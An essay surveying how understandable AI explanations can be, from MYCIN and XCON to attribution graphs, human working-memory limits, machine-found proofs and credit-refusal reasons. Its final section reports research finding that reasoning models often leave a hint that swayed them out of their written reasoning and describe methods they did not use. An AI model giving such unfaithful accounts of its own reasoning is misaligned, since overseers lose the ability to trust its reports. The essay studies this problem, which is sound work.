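MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. People wrote its roughly 500 rules in ordinary medical terms. To identify a bacterium, MYCIN looked for rules that could do so, then tried to check whether their conditions held by using other rules or asking the doctor. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

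The rules also combined simply. If two of them supported the same bacterium with certainties of 0.6 and 0.7, the combined certainty was 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88, regardless of the order in which they fired. A doctor could see from both rules roughly how much each had contributed.

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he reported that the rules left out the reasons behind them. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors follow it because the drug stains growing teeth, but the rule didn't mention teeth. Another rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. The order looked arbitrary because the rule didn't state its purpose, which was to keep MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic.

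MYCIN's traces accurately reported its computation and used the right names. They left out the reason for its rule against giving tetracycline to young children, which is that the drug can stain their teeth, because that reason played no part in the computation. But a student who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it, for example when tetracycline is the only drug that could save a child's life. Writing down the reasons can fix this, and Clancey later built a version that kept the strategy for diagnosis separate from the medical facts. However, the added knowledge gives people more to maintain.

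Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a rule-based system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year because the company kept introducing new products. Maintaining it therefore meant making about 12 rule changes per working day.

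Any single XCON rule was readable, but its effect depended on the others. When the conditions of several rules held at once, a general procedure chose which one to apply, so a new rule could stop an old one from firing without referring to it. The 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs presumably didn't interact, but a programmer who changed a rule had to know which ones did. The company eventually restructured the rules with a method called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). Clancey had run into much the same trouble on a smaller scale.

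### Plans made of small causal models

People wrote the rules of MYCIN and XCON, but AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) learns its own. Each rule is a small model of cause and effect that links an action in a certain situation to its result. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) describes how such a system could plan and explain itself in a single process.

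The system starts from the goal and looks for a model whose result is that goal. The model's conditions become new goals, and the system repeats this until it reaches something it can do now. For each step, it also looks for models that predict the step will fail. These serve as arguments against the plan, called attacks, and the system searches for a counterattack to each. A plan counts as an explanation if the system can counter every attack it has found.

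In the paper's example, a thirsty agent walking to a water hole sees a dark shape on the path. It has seen a snake nearby, so the shape is an argument against walking on. The agent throws a stone to see whether the shape moves. If asked why, it could answer that it was testing whether the shape was a snake, and that if it wasn't, it could carry on to the water hole.

This is a good answer because it includes the purpose of the action, and Clancey's students would have welcomed something similar. It is also short because it needs only one branch of the plan. Eberding and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "what if" questions in the same way, by adding a hypothetical fact and checking which arguments it attacks.

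The complete explanation is much bigger because it includes dangers that haven't arisen, so that the system can adapt quickly if they do. A plan of 10 steps with three possible attacks on each step and one counterattack for each attack contains 70 arguments, and further arguments may attack the counterattacks. Eberding and colleagues define an explanation without reference to whoever receives it. They want the system to explain its surroundings to itself, so the size is less of a problem for them than for us.

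The evidence so far is very limited. The snake example is only an illustration, and the paper reports no tests of the method on a larger task or with human readers. When the paper was published, AERA could not yet handle conflicting goals or competing ways to reach the same goal, and the researchers were still adding the part that deals with arguments. It is not yet known whether the answers stay short when a plan draws on thousands of learned models.

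A related system, Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), shows how merging evidence can hide interactions. NARS gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favor, and a confidence, usually w ÷ (w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. Suppose a car braked in time all nine times the road was dry and none of the nine times it was icy. If NARS merges the two sets of evidence, the belief "braking works in time" has a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95. Nine successes and nine failures with no pattern would give the same two numbers. NARS can hold separate beliefs about dry and icy roads, but no one could tell from the merged numbers that it needs them.

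### Attribution graphs of language models

Sparse autoencoders can list the active features in a language model, but they don't show how those features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a diagram of these effects called an attribution graph. They replaced the model's blocks of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a block does to its input. The graph has a node for each active feature, each word of the prompt and each likely next word. A link between two nodes shows how much one adds to the other.

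In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original only half of the time. The researchers added "error" nodes to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

In the full graphs, about a hundred features are active at each word, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers therefore remove the nodes and links that matter least for the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces what the graph explains by about 20%. The next table shows this trade-off for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. "Completeness" is roughly the share of the influence on important nodes that the graph accounts for, and the last column is the number of possible pairs among the remaining nodes.

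| Nodes left | Completeness | Possible pairs of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

Even after pruning, many graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimates that it gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It adds that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

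The successes are still impressive. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a shortcut to "Austin" that didn't go through Texas. As with the car's three warning models, removing one route to the answer leaves the support from the other.

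An addition problem shows a closer kind of interaction. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Neither kind of route gives 95 by itself. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph was therefore a good but imperfect guide to the effects of these changes.

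A language model uses attention to select which earlier words to take information from. The original graphs treated those selections as given, so for some prompts they left out the most interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on this research, introduced a way to break down attention too.

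In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note that a person can need one to two hours to sort the features of a single graph into meaningful groups. They used a language model instead, at a cost of about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found the intermediate step 97 times. In an automatic test of whether a group's description fits its features, the model's groups did at least as well as those made by people.

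The method is less helpful for interactions, because it sorts features by their descriptions and ignores the links between them. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. Patel and colleagues also ran it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had another model choose the 10 most interesting graphs. They thought two of these were worth presenting.

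A more basic difficulty is that a graph describes one state of the network, and removing a feature can change which other features are active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied small language models using sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Standard graphs hold this selection fixed. In one pair of layers, their predictions of the resulting change had a typical error of 74%, compared with 12% when Li selected the features again.

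This is weaker evidence that features interact than it looks, because some of the interaction comes from the autoencoder and not from the network. A feature just below the cutoff counts as absent, so a tiny increase can make it appear at nearly full strength. When Li fed the more accurate predictions back into the model, they were worse than the standard ones at showing how its choice of verb forms would change. The features that appeared and disappeared made the change look larger than it was in the model itself.

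### Does modular structure keep interactions local?

Explaining a decision that depends on many models may take fewer tests than the number of possible groups suggests. Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complex systems tend to consist of modules that interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with each other. Suppose 20 models form five modules of four, and each module passes on a single yes or no. Each module has 15 groups of models to test, and the five modules themselves form 31 groups, so there are 5 × 15 + 31 = 106 tests instead of over a million.

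If real systems are like this, we can explain a decision one level at a time. The passenger learns that at least two warning models fired, and an accident investigator who wants to know why the radar model fired can examine that model and ignore the others. Engineers can also design systems this way. According to Marra and colleagues, a system that combines neural networks and rules is interpretable if its symbols mean what people think they mean and its reasoning is of limited complexity.

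There is some evidence of such structure in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Training can also simplify this structure. After the extra training described in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a model needed 3.4 times fewer attention heads (the units that move information between words) to account for 90% of a typical link in an attribution graph.

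A hundred neurons is very few in a network with hundreds of thousands, but a lot compared with three warning models. Small circuits can also be misleading. A commenter on the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that researchers who remove many nodes at once can end up with almost any small circuit they like, because the effects of the removed nodes may cancel out. If one node adds 4 to a score and another subtracts 4, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter.

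Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested more directly whether language models have a separate module for each task. They looked for the parts that five models used on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. When they counted attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as parts, the models used mostly the same parts across examples of a task. But removing those parts typically hurt performance on other tasks about as much, so the parts were shared between tasks. When they looked at single neurons, removing the neurons used for a task hurt performance on that task far more than removing those used for another task. However, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons used for a typical example.

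So the large parts were too general to explain a particular task, and the small ones varied too much from one example to the next. But this result depends partly on the method used to find circuits. Two methods produced less similar circuits for the same task than one of them produced for two different tasks. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The circuit changed with the structure of the sentence, but the circuits fell into a few clusters. A few explanations, each for a different kind of sentence, might therefore work where a single general one doesn't.

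Even in a system that looks modular, models that share parts can fail together. Suppose the car's three warning models all use the same estimate of its speed. If that estimate is too high, all three may fire at once, and the passenger will hear that three models agreed, although a single error caused all the warnings. The explanation "at least two of the three warned of a collision" would still describe the vote accurately, but an investigator would have to look inside all three models to find out why they agreed.

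## How much of an explanation a person can follow, and what shortening it costs

An accident investigator has time to inspect three warning models but not three thousand, so at some size a decision becomes too big to follow. One test is whether a person could do the model's calculations by hand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time.

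A model can be simulatable even if its parts don't mean anything. Anyone can work through the small stop/go network by hand, although its unit h1 stands for neither pedestrians nor red lights.

A model can be too big to read in full even when a single decision is easy to follow. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has over a million end points, but a person can trace one decision by answering the 20 questions on its path. A weighted sum has no such short path because every decision uses every input. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

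People disagree about how much time is reasonable for working through a model's calculations, but human limits restrict how far they can disagree. A minute and a week differ by a factor of about 10,000. A language model that uses a billion weights for each word would take too long by any standard, since a person doing one multiplication per second would need over 30 years per word. Researchers who want simulatable models therefore keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees.

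### How many variables people can consider together

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tried to find how many interacting variables people can keep track of. Their 30 participants were academics and graduate students who had experience with this kind of data. They had to complete sentences describing bar charts of made-up results on everyday topics. In a two-way interaction, for instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as icing, could change the size of that difference. Each variable had two values, so a full chart needs 8 bars for three variables, 16 for four and 32 for five.

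The researchers kept the amount of reading about equal by comparing, for example, one three-way interaction with two separate two-way ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants working on four-way interactions made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On a five-way interaction, people did no better than guessing. These results fit other memory research, such as the estimate in *The Magical Mystery Four* that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in working memory.

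The limit of four applies to variables that people have to consider all at once. If we know that a hall light is on when an odd number of its 20 switches are up, we can tell whether it is on by counting the switches one at a time. *An alternative to the black box* uses the limit to justify allowing only three variables below the first question of a decision tree. This is probably stricter than necessary, since a reader can answer one question and then forget it before the next.

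Halford also warned that workers with too many variables to consider may simplify the task and so make the wrong decision. Readers of a complicated explanation could likewise follow a simplified version of it instead, without noticing.

### Longer rules and visible formulas

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much longer people take to use an explanation when it is more complex. They asked people to apply short lists of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would alter it. The researchers kept 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions.

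| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in the outcome of each line | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds |
| Naming the new concepts instead of writing them out each time | 8–13 seconds |

New concepts slowed readers much more than extra lines did. The last row is surprising, because one would expect names to save time. Perhaps readers had to keep looking up the definitions. Names may work better once people know them by heart, just as the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember for anyone who recognises the CIA, FBI and NSA.

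None of these changes had a statistically clear effect on accuracy, so people coped with the extra complexity by taking longer. But the longest list had only ten lines, plus definitions in some versions. There is no reason to think that people would stay accurate, or still need only one second per line, with the 6,200 rules of the computer-configuration system XCON. Even at that rate, the rules would add almost two hours to a decision.

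Showing people more of a model can make them worse at judging it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first, with 1,250 people, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. For some people the model used only two of the facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms), and for others it used all eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, a weighted sum.

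People who saw the formula with two inputs guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw it with eight inputs guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Eight inputs were too many even though the formula was a weighted sum, which is the easiest case because its inputs don't interact.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though they could see how it was calculated. The difference essentially disappeared in the fourth experiment, when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the formula had apparently distracted people from the apartment itself.

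The participants were members of the public doing a short online task for a few dollars, and a professional valuer might do better. The eight-input formula is still simulatable by Lipton's definition, since anyone could do the sum in a minute or two, but most participants presumably didn't. People may not understand a model in practice even if they could work through it by hand.

### Removing details and grouping them

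A shorter explanation could save the reader effort, improve the reader's understanding, or both. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tried to separate these benefits. In their example, a logic program classifies a flower as scented if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower counts as needing water if it grows in water or mud. The program's explanation for a particular flower can be shortened by removing a detail, grouping two details, or both.

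| Version | Why this flower has a scent |
|---|---|
| Full | It has spiky leaves, needs water because it grows in water, and has a large head |
| Removal | It needs water because it grows in water, and has a large head |
| Clustering | It has spiky leaves, needs water because it grows in water or mud, and has a large head |
| Both | It needs water because it grows in water or mud, and has a large head |

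The spiky leaves can go because every flower in the set has them. In the experiment, participants learned about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind they saw two examples with explanations, and then classified six new ones without any. The researchers used accuracy on the new examples as the measure of understanding and answer time as the measure of effort. They assigned people at random to one version, with 19 getting the full explanations, 19 clustering, 15 removal and 44 both. (These add up to 97, although the paper gives 99.)

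| Comparison | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering against full | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal against full | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both against full | higher (p = 0.016) | faster (p = 0.018) |
| Both against clustering | no significant difference | faster (p = 0.017) |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence about understanding is a little fragile, because neither accuracy result meets the threshold of p < 0.0083 that a standard correction for six comparisons among four groups would require. The evidence about effort depends on adding removal to clustering. Removal alone didn't make people significantly faster, though with only 15 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

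Participants who had the better explanations did not feel more confident than the others or rate their explanations as more useful. So asking people whether an explanation helped them may not show whether it did.

Shortening the rule by grouping water and mud is always safe here because the program treats them alike, but dropping the condition about spiky leaves is safe only for this set of flowers. Someone who learned the shorter rule would wrongly expect a flower with smooth leaves, a large head and wet roots to have a scent.

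### Proofs that machines find

In most AI systems, problems of meaning and quantity occur together. Mathematical proofs let us study the problem of quantity alone, because every symbol in them has an exact definition.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to solve the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. It asks whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The program had one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions:

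x3 or x4 or x5

not x3 or not x4 or not x5

The first condition rules out three blues and the second rules out three reds. The computer found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824. For 7,825 it split the problem into about a million cases and showed that each led to a contradiction. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 25 characters per second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read it.

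We know what every variable stands for, and each step is trivial. Another program checked the proof, so we can be sure that the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825. But nobody can read the proof to find out why it happens at that number. The researchers also produced a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which a computer can rebuild the proof. Compressing a proof to save computer memory doesn't necessarily make it easier for people to understand. Reading this version would still take over 80 years, and a person would learn even less from it than from the full proof.

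Those 200 terabytes are the length of one proof, though, and a different proof of the same fact could be much shorter. People can also improve a first version, as they did with a proof that an AI system found in 2026. An internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians in all, then wrote a short, checked and "digested" version that is simpler and somewhat more general than the model's proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, says that people still play a vital role in digesting and improving such a proof.

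Another example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers. Many researchers had assumed that no method could beat this by a power of n, but Anthropic's Claude found one that does. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report that they worked to understand, simplify and strengthen Claude's method, reaching a running time of n^1.9992. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. For a billion numbers, the new exponent means less than 2% fewer steps, but the result refutes a hypothesis on which researchers had built a large body of theory.

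Nine days after the date of that first paper came a further simplification. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a much shorter argument, and its central idea fits in a few lines. The algorithm needs many sums of the form p1·q1 + p2·q2. It calculates each one in a roundabout way, using extra numbers x1, x2, y1, y2 and y3 that can have any value. With q3 = −q1 − q2,

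(x1 + p1)(y1 + q1) + (x2 − p1)y1 + (x1 + p2)(y2 + q2) + (x2 − p2)y2 + x1(y3 + q3) + x2·y3 − (x1 + x2)(y1 + y2 + y3) = p1·q1 + p2·q2

For example, if p1 = 2, p2 = 3, q1 = 4 and q2 = 5, the answer should be 8 + 15 = 23. When all the extra numbers are 1, the first six products are 15, −1, 24, −2, −8 and 1, which add up to 29. Subtracting the last product, 6, gives 23.

The algorithm replaces two multiplications with seven, but it can choose the extra numbers freely, and it chooses them so that each of the first six products can be used in many other sums. If each of those products is used in 81 sums, a sum needs only 6/81, or about 0.07, shared multiplications, plus the seventh, which it subtracts. That makes about 1.07 multiplications per sum instead of 2, and the algorithm repeats this on smaller and smaller blocks. The rest of the proof shows that enough sharing remains when only some of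 the sums are needed.

The shorter proof also establishes less. Karingula and Lovett show that some exponent below 2 is possible, but theirs is weaker than 1.9992, and they take several earlier results as given. Their version is correct but omits part of the original answer, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether n² can be beaten.

These cases can't show that every machine-found proof has a readable version, because mathematicians spend their time on the proofs they care about most, and we hear about the successes. Even a short proof can be hard to read. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher who received an AI-written solution to an open problem they had posed calls it unfortunate that the proof is over seven pages of mathematics. AI systems also learn from human mathematics. The proof about unit distances relies on ideas that mathematicians already had, which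 must have made it easier to understand than the inner workings of a network would be. Machines may increasingly help people understand proofs too, since Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to search for simplifications.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

Leaving the spiky leaves out of the flower rule made it simpler but wrong about some flowers. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable, because for some decisions by advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a neural network considers 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing all 100, with the network's weights, would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important would be easy to understand, but Yampolskiy calls such an explanation inaccurate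 because the other 98 facts also contributed.

Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument about compression. There are four strings of two binary digits (00, 01, 10 and 11) but only three shorter strings (0, 1 and the empty string), so no method can shorten all four and still recover each one. The same is true of strings of any length, so if an explanation is a compressed copy of a system, some systems have no exact explanation shorter than themselves.

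That is true of some systems, but we can't use it to tell which ones. For example, the one-line rule explains the stop/go network exactly and is shorter than the network.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, avoids this problem by measuring a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs as f. The network and the one-line rule then have the same complexity. Rao's theorem is that if an explanation g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant c, so that

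K(g) < K(f) − c

then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes two sentences. If g and f always agreed, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. But then f could not need a longer one.

The theorem is correct, though it follows almost directly from the definition. It is also hard to apply, because there is no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. We usually can't tell how much shorter a network's description could be, just as we can't tell from the first version of a proof how short it could become.

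An explanation that is wrong on at least one input may be wrong on very few. For example, a system might have a million possible inputs and follow a simple rule on all but 1,000 of them, with no pattern to the exceptions. Listing the exceptions would typically take over 11,000 bits, so the rule alone is far simpler than the system, yet it is right in 99.9% of cases.

Rules with no pattern are much harder to shorten. A completely random rule for 20 yes-or-no inputs is a table of about a million random answers. Rao's calculation shows that an explanation up to about 18% of the table's length, which is still far more than anybody could read, will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. Rao states that this is true of any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that can't be right, because we could copy nearly the whole table and guess the last few answers. Real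 systems are not random, however, or they could not learn anything from examples.

A more important objection is that Rao and Yampolskiy expect an explanation to substitute for the whole system, whereas people usually ask about one decision. Suppose a lender requires 600 points, and an applicant has lost 150 points for each of two recent defaults. Even perfect results on the other 98 facts would earn only 850 points, so the total can't exceed 550 and the two defaults guarantee a refusal. An explanation that names only those two facts is short and completely accurate. It leaves out how the lender treats applicants without defaults, but that doesn't make it wrong about this one.

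Not every decision has such a reason. Another applicant may miss the threshold by five points after losing one or two points on each of 60 facts. The lender could truthfully say that many small deductions added up, but that wouldn't help the applicant much. Yampolskiy's dilemma applies in cases like this, and it would be worse if the facts also interacted.

Rao agrees that explaining a small region is easier. If a model's output never changes quickly, a single number describes it well enough near any given input. A description of the whole model might need a number for each of many small regions, and ten inputs with ten ranges each make ten billion regions. Rao claims that explanations stay short for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to store all their numbers. An explanation such as "people like you score about 550" is also a poor answer for somebody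 who wants to know why they got their score.

### Using a small model from the start

Yampolskiy considers whether an AI system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but objects that its decisions would then sometimes be worse. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the loss is often negligible. Rudin's paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) starts from nearly the same premise as Yampolskiy, that an explanation that always agreed with a complicated model could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees can't be trusted. Rudin concludes that for important decisions we should use a model people can read.

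The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can draw on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues had a program search for a short list of rules that did the same job. The result predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if that person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
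- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida, though neither is very accurate. The short list isn't necessarily fair, but anybody can see that it uses age and sex, and can object to that.

Small models probably do well here because the future is hard to predict from such data. Semenova, Chen, Rudin and colleagues argued in 2023 that noisy outcomes make a simple model more likely to be about as good as a complicated one, since there is little more for the complicated one to learn. The apartment models fit this pattern, since the one with two inputs was almost exactly as accurate as the one with eight.

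A readable model also lets people find mistakes that its accuracy score doesn't show. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had been saving them. A doctor who can see that asthma lowers the estimated risk will notice that something is wrong.

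Rudin's reply is strongest when the inputs are already meaningful facts, such as age or the number of prior offences. It is weaker for photographs, speech and text, and nobody has a short rule for tasks such as playing Go or translating a letter. Lipton mentions a case in which linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only with heavily engineered inputs. Part of the difficulty had then moved from the model to its inputs.

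This narrows the fifth premise of the argument about explainability, that capable systems decide based on many interacting considerations. For some important decisions, a system that uses only three or four considerations can be about as capable as any other. The premise still holds for the systems that people find most impressive.

### Reasons that explanations leave out

For decades, American lenders have had to choose which reasons to give when they refuse someone credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the main reasons if the applicant asks. It doesn't set a number, but the official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. That number is close to the limits psychologists found, although it comes from practical judgement rather than experiments.

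The reasons a lender gives must be ones it actually used, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. But the lender can choose them in more than one acceptable way. For example, it can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
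|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Debt | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Age of accounts | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 50 | 45 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects debt (30 points short) and recent applications (25 short), while the second selects late payments (40 short) and debt (35 short). Both pairs of factors lowered the score, but they would lead the applicant to change different things. In Miller's terms, the methods answer different contrastive questions. The first explains why this person was refused when others narrowly passed, and the second explains why this person scored less than a typical applicant.

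An accurate reason may also be a poor guide to what matters. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which addresses the stated reason without making them any more likely to repay.

Somebody can check a lender's reasons against its score sheet, but language models explain themselves in free text, and researchers have to test whether that text is true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on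 average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

Both models are now old, and current ones may have different rates. The test also covers only influences that researchers planted, so it doesn't show how often models leave out the ordinary reasons for their answers. But the accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions, and a reader might take the extra detail as a sign of honesty.

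A model can also describe a method it didn't use. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one instead of the separate routes it had used. The model had presumably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and had learned to add in some other way.

People also give misleading explanations. Lipton mentions that officials attribute admissions decisions to qualities like leadership or originality, and that these explanations often conceal racial or gender discrimination. Lipton warns that a system trained to give explanations people like may learn to give plausible but misleading ones. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is short, uses familiar concepts and leads to the right answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the network had added the numbers differently.
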